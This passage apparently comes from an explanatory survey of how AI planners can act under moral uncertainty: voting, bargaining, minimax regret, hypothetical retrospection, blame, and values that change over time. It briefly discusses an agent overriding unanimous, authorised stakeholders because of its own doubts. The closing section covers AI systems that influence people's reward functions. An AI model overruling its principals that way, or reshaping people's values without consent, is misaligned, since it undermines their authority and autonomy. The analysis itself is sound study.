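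Both rules violate a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It says that whether a rule places one plan above another should depend only on how the value structures compare those two plans. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this condition is very hard to meet. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a single consistent ranking while meeting all three of these requirements:

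- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If every value structure ranks one plan above another, the combined ranking does too.
- No single value structure always determines the result.

My Favourite Theory fails the last requirement, because the most credible value structure always determines the result. Pairwise majority meets all three requirements but doesn't always produce a ranking, as the circle of victories showed. Amartya Sen later extended the theorem to numerical scores that have no common scale. A weighted sum on a real common scale avoids the problem, because it also takes into account how much each difference matters.

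Removing dominated plans before voting would restore the original results in the valley, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this solution is fragile. If the system had even a tiny credence in a value structure that ranked late small works above the other plans, nothing would dominate the late small works plan, and it would again widen the spread in the community column.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. One such rule picks a value structure at random, with probability equal to the credence in it, and chooses the option that structure ranks highest. In the valley, the rule would choose the dam with probability 0.45 and wetland restoration with probability 0.55. It would never choose a compromise, even one that scores 99 out of 100 by every standard.

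Drawing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's credences, can also be dangerous when the agent does it repeatedly. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent that could shut down the internet forever and has 0.1 per cent credence in a theory that favours doing so. If the agent draws a theory at every step, the chance that it shuts down the internet within a thousand steps is about 63 per cent.

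### Bargaining between value structures

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates represent the moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, develop a version in which the delegates bargain instead of voting. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which economists apply to negotiations between people. The planner chooses the option that maximises

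$$\prod_i\big(V_i(\pi)-d_i\big)^{C_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the score that value structure i would give to the fallback, the result if the delegates couldn't agree. Only options that do at least as well as the fallback by every value structure are eligible.

This formula doesn't need a common scale. Doubling the nature scores multiplies every plan's result by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Splitting prosperity into two identical value structures with half the weight each makes no difference either, because $x^{0.225}\times x^{0.225}=x^{0.45}$.

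Suppose the fallback score for each value structure is the lowest score it assigns to any of the three undominated plans: 0 for prosperity, 0 for nature and 40 for community continuity. The dam gains nothing for nature and the wetland gains nothing for prosperity, so both have a product of 0. Small works gains 45, 45 and 5, for a product of about 29, and is the choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between plans, which changes the answer. If the dam has probability q and the wetland 1 − q, the product is proportional to $q^{0.45}(1-q)^{0.55}$. It is highest when q is 0.45, which matches the random rule above. The average scores are then 45, 55 and 45.5, slightly better than small works. But as with the earlier coin toss, the valley gets a balanced result only on average.

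The main difficulty is choosing the fallback. Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available scores, the result of picking a theory at random, and doing nothing. If the worst scores are used, counting late small works lowers the community's fallback from 40 to 30 and raises the dam's chance in the best lottery from 45 to 52 per cent. The result of bargaining can therefore also depend on a plan that nobody wants, unless the planner removes it first.

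Bargaining favours good compromises, but a weighted sum can favour them too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe three options whose scores on two theories are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). If the fallback is (0, 0), both rules choose the middle option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. They differ outside this range. When the first theory has a credence of 0.8, the weighted sum chooses the option that scores highest on that theory, while bargaining chooses a lottery that gives the compromise a two-thirds chance.

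In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call whether it is worse an open question. They compare bargaining with a weighted sum that derives its common scale from the structure of each theory's scores, as variance normalisation does, and find that both have many of the properties they wanted.

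The outcome also depends on how many decisions the delegates bargain over, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. If the system must also decide whether to pave a car park in town, nature's delegate could accept the car park in return for a better result in the valley. The delegates could not make this trade if the system considered each decision separately.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a form of bargaining in which each theory's representative receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. This is easy to apply to a charity budget, where 35 per cent of the money could go to nature. It is harder to apply to a decision about whether to dam a valley, because a dam can't be divided in the same way.

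### Voting in simulated trolley problems

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting rules on agents moving around a small grid. Their experiments still clearly show how these rules can fail when an agent learns by trial and error.

In Nash voting, each theory has a delegate, a neural network trained to get the best results by that theory's standards. At every step, the delegates vote for or against the available actions, and the agent multiplies each delegate's votes by the credence in that delegate's theory. Every delegate starts with the same budget, and larger votes use up more of it.

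In the basic trolley problem, doing nothing harms between one and ten people, and diverting the trolley harms one. As the number at risk rises, a smaller credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify diverting it. Under Nash voting, the number made no difference. Each theory's delegate spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence always won, and an agent with 49 per cent credence in utilitarianism would let the trolley hit ten people.

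In another version, the agent could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, with X people on the track | −X | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise, because it is nearly as good as the best action under both theories. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the delegate whose theory had the higher credence used that advantage to get its preferred action. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the delegates without telling them which theory they were facing, the agent sometimes chose the compromise, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the cause.

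Variance voting prevents tactical voting by making each theory's votes proportional to its real preferences, normalised as before. It chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and it responded to the number of people at risk. The second result depends on Ecoffet and Lehman's decision to average the variance over all the situations the agent might meet, so that a choice with unusually high stakes produced unusually strong votes. If they had normalised each two-way choice separately, every theory would have had the same voting strength, and the theory with the higher credence would always have won.

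Variance voting failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people. The action scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, making it the worst option under both. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

A simplified calculation with a single decision shows why. If the number of people at risk is spread evenly between one and ten, the doomsday action multiplies the standard deviation by about 54 for utilitarianism but only by 9 for deontology, so utilitarian votes on the remaining choice become much weaker. To divert the trolley from ten people, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.37 without the doomsday action and 0.78 with it, but the doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

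These experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and some training runs never stabilized. In those cases, they reported results from the stage they judged most representative.

### Saving votes for later decisions

A planning agent makes a series of decisions, which gives a delegate a reason not to spend its whole budget at once. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this by having the agent face two trolley problems in a row with a single budget for both. During the first, the delegates didn't know how many people would be at risk in the second. When the first put few people at risk, they had reason to save votes for the second, which would probably matter more. This made Nash voting somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

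This can reflect strength of preference without a common scale, because each delegate only has to compare its own stakes today with its own stakes later. In the valley, nature's delegate could ignore a decision about repairing a road and save its votes for the dam. The incentive to save disappears at the final decision, when unused votes become worthless. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a delegate could also gain by creating situations in which its rivals have to use up their votes, but they didn't test this.

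Variance voting has no budget, but its delegates still have to predict what the agent will do later. In one experiment, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Utilitarianism assigned no penalty to the lie, while deontology penalized it and penalized the push more heavily. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian delegate voted strongly for the lie because it assumed that the push would follow. The deontological delegate often won the next vote and blocked the push, so the lie achieved nothing. The solution was to train each delegate on the actions the agent took after all the votes were counted, instead of on the actions that delegate preferred.

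The votes can also change the variances that determine their strength. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a problem in which taking either of two routes changes the average variances so that the other route wins. An agent that always takes the winning action would keep switching between the routes during training and never settle on a plan.

### Credences that depend on the situation

All the rules so far use the same credences for every plan. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that the credence in a theory should depend on how reliably the agent can apply it. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The insulin could save many lives if a military blockade continues, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict the outcome well.

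Szabo and Modgil give each theory a reliability between 0 and 1 for each action. They multiply this reliability by the original credence in the theory, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In one case, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges every act by its consequences. The other 0.4 is in a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. The two-level theory has a rule about saving the patient, so its reliability for that action is 1. All the other judgements require difficult predictions, so their reliability is 0.1.

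| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Score by act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score by the two-level theory | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in the two-level theory | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Credence-weighted score | 2.20 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, even though both theories prefer saving the insulin. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that one option be chosen over another if every theory ranks it higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules, including the weighted sum with their adjustment, can violate this principle.

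They don't see the violation as a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

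A weakness of this defence is that the credences differ between the two rooms, so the result depends on where each theory places its zero, which is arbitrary on an expected-utility scale. If the two-level theory's scores were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, its ranking of options would be the same, but the left room would score higher, by 1 to 0. A planner could instead include the chance that the blockade ends soon in its forecast. The expected value of the insulin would then fall under both theories, and saving it may no longer be better under both.

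*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, treats unanimity very differently. It proposes a test that includes cases where all the stakeholders agree and the relevant authority has given explicit permission. An agent that picks the unanimously better option in a share c of the trials scores 2c − 1, so a perfect agent scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. An agent that overruled unanimous stakeholders because of its own doubts about their theories would lose points.

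### When the weights stand for people

Any of these formulas would also work with shares of the population in place of credences. Szabo and Modgil interpret their credences as the proportion of people who endorse each theory. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight partly because a survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for them. But the arguments for using credences don't automatically apply to shares of supporters.

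The difference is clearest when a decision comes up many times. Suppose a ministry faces a hundred identical valleys and has the credences in the original table. If the credences express its doubts about values, and those doubts stay the same, building a hundred dams is consistent because the dam is its best guess each time. But if they represent shares of the country's residents, the 35 per cent who care most about nature lose every time and have good reason to complain. The difference also matters for Szabo and Modgil's adjustment, which lowers the credence in a theory when a robot has a slow processor. This may be sensible if the credence expresses doubt, but if it represents people, they lose influence because of the robot's slow processor.

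People can also exaggerate their preferences to get more influence, whereas a planner can calculate directly how strongly a theory favors each option. Even when new arguments justify reducing the planner's credence in a theory to almost nothing, they don't justify ignoring the residents who remain unconvinced.

Some systems use weights that explicitly represent people. In *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025), language models propose strategies, simulated stakeholders rank them, and a Borda count combines the rankings, weighted by each stakeholder's influence. Replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered the system's average score by 2.4 points out of 50 across 30 invented scenarios. This is little evidence about fairness, because a language model gave the scores and judged qualities such as clarity and feasibility, not whether each group got its due. The method also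 doesn't determine how much influence each group should have.

Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that several conflicting positions can be morally acceptable in the same case, and rejects the assumption that moral disagreement is mainly uncertainty about which single theory is correct. He also objects to systems that only add up scores, because careful discussion can change how people understand a situation and make the earlier weights obsolete. His alternative generates and examines arguments from different perspectives, but must still weigh the remaining reasons against each other at the end.

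Bargaining fits disagreement better than most of the other rules, because economists designed it for people with competing claims. The fallback can then be whatever would actually happen without an agreement. If the valley's residents can't agree, they might do nothing for several years and end up with late small works, which scores 40, 40 and 30. People who care most about nature would prefer that to the dam, and people who care most about prosperity would prefer it to the wetland. Without lotteries, small works is then the only plan that all three groups would accept.

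## Judging a plan from the end of each branch

Bargaining isn't the only rule that selects small works. Minimax regret also selects it. This is the Tchebycheff rule described earlier, with equal weights and the best available score in each column as the ideal point. A plan's regret under a value structure is its shortfall from that best score:

$$r_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_i(\pi')-V_i(\pi)$$

The planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

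| Plan | Prosperity | Nature | Community continuity | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Wetland | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Small works | 55 | 55 | 5 | 55 |

In *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, Parker (2023) credits Leonard Savage and Jürg Niehans with introducing the rule independently. It is usually applied to uncertainty about facts, with a column for each possible state of the world. Here each column is a value structure, so the scores in different columns must share a common scale. If we double the prosperity scores, the largest regret for small works rises to 110 while the dam's stays at 100, and the planner builds the dam.

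Adding late small works to the list doesn't change the choice, because a dominated plan never raises the best score in a column. Adding an undominated plan can change it, even if nobody would pick that plan. Suppose an even larger dam scored 150 for prosperity, −20 for nature and 0 for community continuity. Small works would then fall 105 points short on prosperity, and the original dam would have the smallest maximum regret.

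The rule also does not use credences. If the planner takes the credence-weighted average of each plan's regrets instead of the largest, the dam gets 37 and the other two plans get 45. The plan with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest credence-weighted score, because the best score in each column is the same for every plan.

### Bad luck and bad decisions

People regret bad luck as well as bad choices. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, gives the example of someone who decides not to invest their savings in a risky company. Six months later, the company has made its shareholders rich. The person may regret the decision and still think it was right, given what they knew at the time.

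Hansson therefore replaces predicted regret with a test he calls hypothetical retrospection. The decision maker imagines looking back from a later point in one branch and asks whether the decision was morally acceptable given the information available when they made it. They then repeat this for other branches, looking for an option that is acceptable from every viewpoint.

Someone looking back from the end of one branch can defend a decision by citing what could have happened in the others. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, and no fire breaks out. The owner can still defend the purchase, because the alarm could have saved lives in a fire. If a fire had broken out, the owner could also have defended not buying a much more expensive sprinkler system, because a fire was unlikely and the money had other uses.

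Suppose the planning system chooses small works in the valley and a great flood follows. A family in a flooded house asks why there is no dam. The system can answer that the chance of a great flood was only 30 per cent, while a dam would certainly have put the house under water. If it had built the dam, it couldn't appeal to chance, because the family was certain to lose the house. It would have to argue that the power and irrigation were worth the loss.

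The test covers the whole branch, including how events unfolded, not only its final state. It uses the moral values the decision maker holds when deliberating, even if they expect those values to change.

Hansson developed the test partly because he was dissatisfied with expected utility. Risk analysts usually treat a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die as equivalent to one certain death. Hansson observes that companies rarely defend an accident as an acceptable part of a policy with the best expected results. They admit that they should have done more, or they blame someone else. He concludes that expected utility is unstable, because people are no longer satisfied with it once a disaster it allowed for has happened. But a company facing lawsuits and grieving families has other reasons not to mention its calculations, so its silence is weak evidence that they were wrong.

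Sometimes no option is acceptable from every viewpoint. Precautions that would satisfy the victims of a very unlikely accident may cost too much to defend in the likelier branches without an accident. Hansson treats such cases as moral dilemmas and recommends the option whose worst violation is mildest. If f(a, v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, the rule is

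$$\min_a\max_v f(a,v)$$

This resembles a worst-case rule, but f already accounts for the probabilities known at the time of the decision. A terrible outcome can therefore count for little if it was very unlikely and preventing it would have required giving up a great deal. Hansson suggests applying the rule by looking, for each option, for the branch where it would be hardest to defend.

### Turning viewpoints into arguments

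Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the test into a program. Since Hansson doesn't give steps for comparing branches, they used arguments that attack one another. The program makes one argument from the end of each branch, claiming that the action was acceptable even though it led there. An argument for one action attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these "critical questions" is yes:

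1. Did the other branch violate a moral principle that this branch did not?
2. Was the other action more likely to violate that principle?

With a utility function, an AI system can compare branches by their utility and actions by their expected utility. Judging an action by its expected utility at the time it was chosen avoids counting bad luck as a bad decision.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads. Someone who loses the toss gets nothing, which is worse than an apple. This is an argument for choosing the apple, but it fails the second question because the toss had the better expected result. The argument from the winning branch passes both questions and attacks the choice of the apple. The toss is therefore the only option free from attack.

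If every action has some branch under attack, the program adds up the probabilities of each action's branches that are not under attack and chooses the action with the highest total. In the main test case, a student asks an automated university library for help the night before a test. Loan records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. If the system recommends that book, the student's chance of passing rises from 30 to 54 per cent, but the recommendation uses the other students' data without their consent.

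When passing the test is all that matters, nothing attacks the recommendation. When the researchers add a rule against misusing data, both branches in which the system says nothing attack every branch in which it recommends the book. The total probability of unattacked branches is then 0 for recommending and 0.3 for saying nothing, so the system says nothing.

Kolker and colleagues expect such arguments to make sense to people because they resemble a conversation in which one person criticises a decision and another defends it. The library example shows that the program can produce these arguments, but the researchers didn't test whether people found them convincing.

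### Whether to steal insulin

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method from single actions to whole plans. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, his next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits. Stealing the insulin puts Carla at risk and may not save him.

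The planner uses two of the moral considerations introduced earlier. One is a utility that counts each death as −10, and the other is an absolute rule against stealing.

| Plan | Branch | Probability | Utility | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives both hours | 0.16 | 0 | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | No |
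| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | Yes |

The expected utility is −5 for stealing at once and −8.4 for waiting. Hal could also wait an hour and then steal if he is still alive, but that plan has an expected utility of −8 and may also break the rule, so stealing at once dominates it.

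Stealing has the higher expected utility, so a stealing branch can attack any waiting branch that has less utility than it does. The stealing branch in which both people live attacks the two branches in which Hal dies waiting. The other stealing branches have no more utility than those two, so they attack nothing. Every waiting branch attacks every stealing branch because stealing breaks the rule.

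A plan's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in a branch under attack, summed over the moral theories. For waiting, this is 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84. For stealing, it is 1, because every branch breaks the rule. If the two theories rank equally, the planner recommends that Hal wait.

The people responsible for the system can also rank one theory above the other. As with the audiences in value-based argumentation, an attack then fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan under attack. If utility is ranked first, the non-acceptability of stealing drops to 0 and Hal steals. He waits if the rule is ranked first, because the non-acceptability of waiting then drops to 0. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so with utility first, Hal would steal even if stealing improved the expected utility by only 0.01.

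### Why it matters how the planner counts attacks

Kolker and colleagues also give a formula for non-acceptability, which they describe as equivalent to the definition in words:

$$N(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h)\,|X(h)|$$

Here h is a branch of plan π, P(h) is its probability and X(h) is the set of attacks on it, with one entry for each combination of a theory and an attacking branch. All three waiting branches attack each stealing branch, so the formula gives stealing a non-acceptability of 3, although the published diagram shows 1. Waiting gets 0.84 either way, because only one stealing branch attacks it.

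Waiting wins under both versions here, but a trivial change to the model could alter that. Suppose the model divides the branch in which both people live into four, according to which of four buses passes Carla's house. Each branch in which Hal dies waiting now has four attackers, so the formula gives 4 × 0.84 = 3.36 for waiting. Stealing still gets 3, which is now the lower score, so the formula favors stealing even though the buses are irrelevant to the choice. If each theory counts only once per branch, the scores stay at 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so waiting still wins.

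The 2025 algorithm would avoid this mistake, because it merges branches that have the same worth under every consideration. But it wouldn't merge four branches with utilities of 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03, and such tiny differences could change the choice in the same way.

The formula would also reverse the result in the library case. Four branches in which the student passes after a recommendation attack the one in which the student fails without it. That branch has a probability of 0.7, so saying nothing would score 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Each branch of recommending has two attackers, for a total of 2, which is lower, so the system would recommend the book. There are four passing branches only because the model records whether the student used the book and whether other students learned about the data. Neither detail has any moral weight in that version of the case. Without them, there would be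 one attacker, and saying nothing would win with a score of 0.7 against 2.

A planner should therefore count each theory at most once per branch. Dividing a branch into equivalent parts then only divides its probability, and the total stays the same.

### Results from a larger version

In the full experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and the planner divides this time into 20 steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and having to wait. Once inside, he can leave a large payment, which has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small one, which has a 10 per cent chance. Without her insulin, Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. Under one theory, only Hal's welfare now counts, and under another, only Carla's.

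The planner first finds the undominated plans by storing a set of vectors at each state, as described earlier. It then compares these plans by their arguments. The model has 286 state-time pairs, each a situation at a particular step. The search explored 243 of them, or nearly 85 per cent, so its heuristic saved little work on a problem this small. It found eight undominated plans, and each run took less than a tenth of a second.

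| Theories | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla ranked above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and an absolute rule against stealing, ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and a rule that allows stealing with compensation | Steal and leave the large payment | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues' results indicate that the non-acceptability of 0.109 comes entirely from attacks by Carla's theory. It falls to 0 for the same expected results when Hal's theory ranks above Carla's, and that ranking blocks only the attacks from Carla's theory. Hal's theory has no ground for attack, since stealing gives him the best expected result even if it fails. Kolker and colleagues suggest instead that the 0.109 probably comes from branches in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway.

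The absolute rule raises non-acceptability by 0.128 (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4), which is Hal's chance of getting the insulin if he has to avoid being caught and survive two steps. With the compensation rule, the increase should be 30 per cent of this, or 0.038, because the large payment fails to cover the cost 30 per cent of the time. That gives the reported 0.147. The published results list Carla's theory below Hal's in this run, but 0.147 fits equal ranks. These figures suggest that the program counted each theory once per branch.

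The same arithmetic shows that the rule against stealing isn't very absolute. When the planner evaluates the plan as a whole, any chance of theft violates the rule. But the total includes only the branches in which Hal steals, and he usually dies or gets caught first. A plan to steal therefore becomes more acceptable under the rule as it becomes less likely to succeed, though the intention is the same.

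Kolker and colleagues also tested the planner with a practical goal and a budget. They added the budget to prevent what they call positive moral loops, in which, for example, an investment system gives money to charity until its owner is bankrupt. Hal's goal was to get insulin, each step cost 1, and the expected cost could not exceed 18.5. The planner chose a plan that involved stealing, and that plan had a non-acceptability of 0 even under the absolute rule.

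This was probably because waiting for all 20 steps would exceed the budget. If every plan within the budget involves some chance of stealing, no plan can attack another for it. A non-acceptability of 0 therefore means only that no alternative on the list gives grounds for an attack, and the plan may still break rules.

### A harsh test for compromises

In the valley, this method chooses differently from minimax regret. Suppose each plan leads with certainty to its scores in the original table, and the three value structures rank equally. A value structure then attacks a plan whenever another plan scores higher on that value. Prosperity attacks the wetland, while nature and community continuity attack the dam. All three attack small works. The non-acceptability is 1 for the wetland, 2 for the dam and 3 for small works, so the planner restores the wetland.

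Small works comes last because it isn't best in any column, and falling short by 1 point counts as much as falling short by 100. We could weight the attacks by credence, which gives 0.45 against the wetland, 0.55 against the dam and 1 against small works. But this is equivalent to choosing the plan most likely to be best, which also ignores how far each plan falls short.

Hansson's rule for dilemmas doesn't have this problem, because it compares degrees of violation. If the small works plan is mildly unsatisfactory from every viewpoint and the other two are each indefensible from at least one, the rule selects small works. Kolker and colleagues replaced the degrees with a yes-or-no attack, which is easier to compute but loses the information that would favour a compromise.

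### Long branches and early harms

A plan can also have too many branches to compare. If one event each year can turn out in two ways, a fifty-year plan for the valley has more than a quadrillion branches, and the planner has to compare them with the branches of every other plan. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially. They suggest looking only a few steps ahead or examining a random sample of branches, and recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A random sample could easily miss a rare disaster, which may be the branch where a plan is hardest to defend.

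The planner also evaluates each branch only from its end, whereas Hansson allows viewpoints along the way. In their earlier paper, Kolker and colleagues ask whether it is right to ignore someone's unhappiness if they receive compensation before the branch ends. Suppose the dam forces families into temporary housing for ten years and then gives them better homes than their old ones. A utility can include the bad years, but the later benefits may cancel them out in the total. Someone looking back from the fifth year would ask whether the system could justify those conditions to the families living in them.

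### Responsibility when other people act

These methods treat other people's actions as chance events, like the weather. But we often judge an agent differently for causing harm than for failing to prevent harm that someone else caused. The study of the childcare robot by Grandi and colleagues defines two kinds of blame that a planner can predict in advance:

- An agent is actively blameworthy if its plan guarantees that a value will be violated, whatever anyone else does, when another plan could have avoided this.
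- An agent is passively blameworthy if a value is violated and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently, given what everyone else did.

Grandi and colleagues introduced these ideas because plans often tie when compared by their best or worst cases. Suppose several agents share the goal of emptying a bin. In the best case, someone else empties it, so an optimistic agent is indifferent between helping and doing nothing. If it considers blame, it empties the bin, because otherwise it could be passively blameworthy for leaving it full.

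The childcare robot has the opposite problem. In the worst case, Adam blocks everything the robot tries to do while Beth moves the toys in the most harmful way, so a pessimistic robot finds all its plans equally bad. If the robot considers blame, it still has a reason not to take a toy from a child, because it isn't to blame if Beth takes the toy instead.

Parker proposes several rules for using blame to choose between plans, which Grandi and colleagues did not do. In the simplest, the system lists every violation for which it could be passively responsible in any branch of each plan, then chooses the plan with the less serious list. This rule can favour a plan that is worse in every branch. Suppose plan A breaks a promise if the town downstream goes to court, damages a meadow if the town negotiates and causes a delay if it does nothing. Plan B breaks the promise and damages the meadow in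 all three cases. If the system could have prevented each violation, A's list has three entries and B's has only two, so the system chooses B.

Under Parker's other rules, the agent evaluates each branch separately and compares plans by their worst branch. These rules adapt minimax regret to values that are either satisfied or violated. The agent's regret in a branch consists of the violations it could have prevented and the values it satisfied but could have violated.

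An agent may be able to prevent either of two violations but not both. If the robot keeps its only toy, neither Adam nor Beth has one. The robot is passively responsible for both failures because it could have given the toy to either child, even though it could not have avoided both failures. Parker therefore defines complete responsibility, which covers a set of violations only if the agent could have prevented them all at once, and calls the regret based on it consistent regret. Under either version of regret, an agent can still prefer a plan that is worse in every branch if the importance of one value depends on whether another is satisfied.

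Parker tested the rules in a simulation with two agents. Each chose one of four actions without knowing the other's choice, and the program randomly set which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. The values had weights of 40, 10, 0 and −50. Parker ran 100,000 trials for each pairing of agents.

| Rule | Same weights, partner uses the same rule | Very different weights, partner uses the same rule | Same weights, partner acts at random |
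|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 33.2 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Worst case | 14.6 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

Optimism worked well when the agents wanted the same things, because both aimed for the same outcome. Consistent regret did better with an unpredictable partner and slightly better when the agents had very different priorities. But a planner that chose both actions together, to help whichever agent was worse off, averaged 48.5 with identical weights and 44.4 with very different ones. Coordination therefore mattered more than the choice of rule. Parker describes the experiment as preliminary, and it covered only single actions in random situations.

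Passive responsibility also depends on the kind of hindsight that Hansson wanted to exclude. Suppose the system builds low embankments, then landowners upstream drain their marshes without warning and the valley floods. Higher embankments would have prevented the flood, so the system is passively responsible for it, even if nobody could have predicted what the landowners would do. Hansson would ask how likely the drainage seemed when the system made its decision. The planner built by Kolker and colleagues can account for that probability, but it would treat the landowners' decision the same way as heavy rain.

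## Futures that change the values judging them

In Hansson's test, the decision maker looks back from the end of a branch but judges it by the values they held at the start. The people who live through the branch may have different values by then. After a dam is built, the newcomers it attracts and the old opponents who have grown fond of the lake may well approve of it, but partly because the decision to build it shaped who lives in the valley and what they want.

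To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the valley's three columns share a common scale, and residents today weight them at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, matching the original credences. After a dam, residents give prosperity 0.8 and the other two values 0.1 each. After a wetland restoration, they give nature 0.7, prosperity 0.2 and community continuity 0.1. Small works, whether done early or late, change nobody's weights.

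| Plan | Scored by residents today | Scored by residents after a dam | Scored by residents after a restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 53 | 84 | 24 |
| Wetland | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Small works | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Late small works | 38 | 39 | 39 |

Each of the two large projects produces residents who rank it first. If the planner scores every plan by the values of the people it would produce, the dam gets 84, the wetland 75 and small works 45. The dam's lead over small works grows from 8 points to 39, although the dam would still generate the same amount of power and flood the same meadows.

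### Choosing for a later self

People face the same problem in their own lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who for many years wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost that desire. He is older now and no longer has it. Most people doubt that his old ambition still gives him a reason to write poems, but that doubt is hard to reconcile with the view that every part of a life counts equally.

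L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the chooser, such as having a first child. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and that becoming one may change what they care about most, so they have no sound way to score the outcome. She suggests they decide instead by whether they want to find out what that life is like and who they would become. A planner with good data on how satisfied parents are would ease the problem of not knowing what parenthood is like, but not the problem of changing values, because the data wouldn't show whether the later self's satisfaction should settle the choice.

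"I'll be glad I did it" fails as a reason for a choice when the person would be glad either way. A parent may be unable to imagine life without their child, but might have been just as attached to the life they would have built without one.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should choose as a group would, using a weighted average of the scores their past, current and future selves give each option. If the valley's planner gave half the weight to today's residents and half to the residents each plan would produce, the dam would score 68.5, the wetland 60 and small works 45. Averaging reduces the advantage a plan gains by producing residents who favor it, but doesn't remove it. The planner also has to choose the weights and put the residents' scores on a common scale.

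These philosophers write mainly about people who choose for themselves. Someone who practises the piano to enjoy it more is changing their own values on purpose. When an AI system changes someone's values, it also matters whether that person consented.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It keeps the states and actions of an ordinary decision process and adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything in a person that affects how they evaluate events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function gives the chance of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together:

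$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. A plan is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$ over all steps, including those at which the person is no longer in state θ. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single plan is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, meaning every θ that some plan could bring about.

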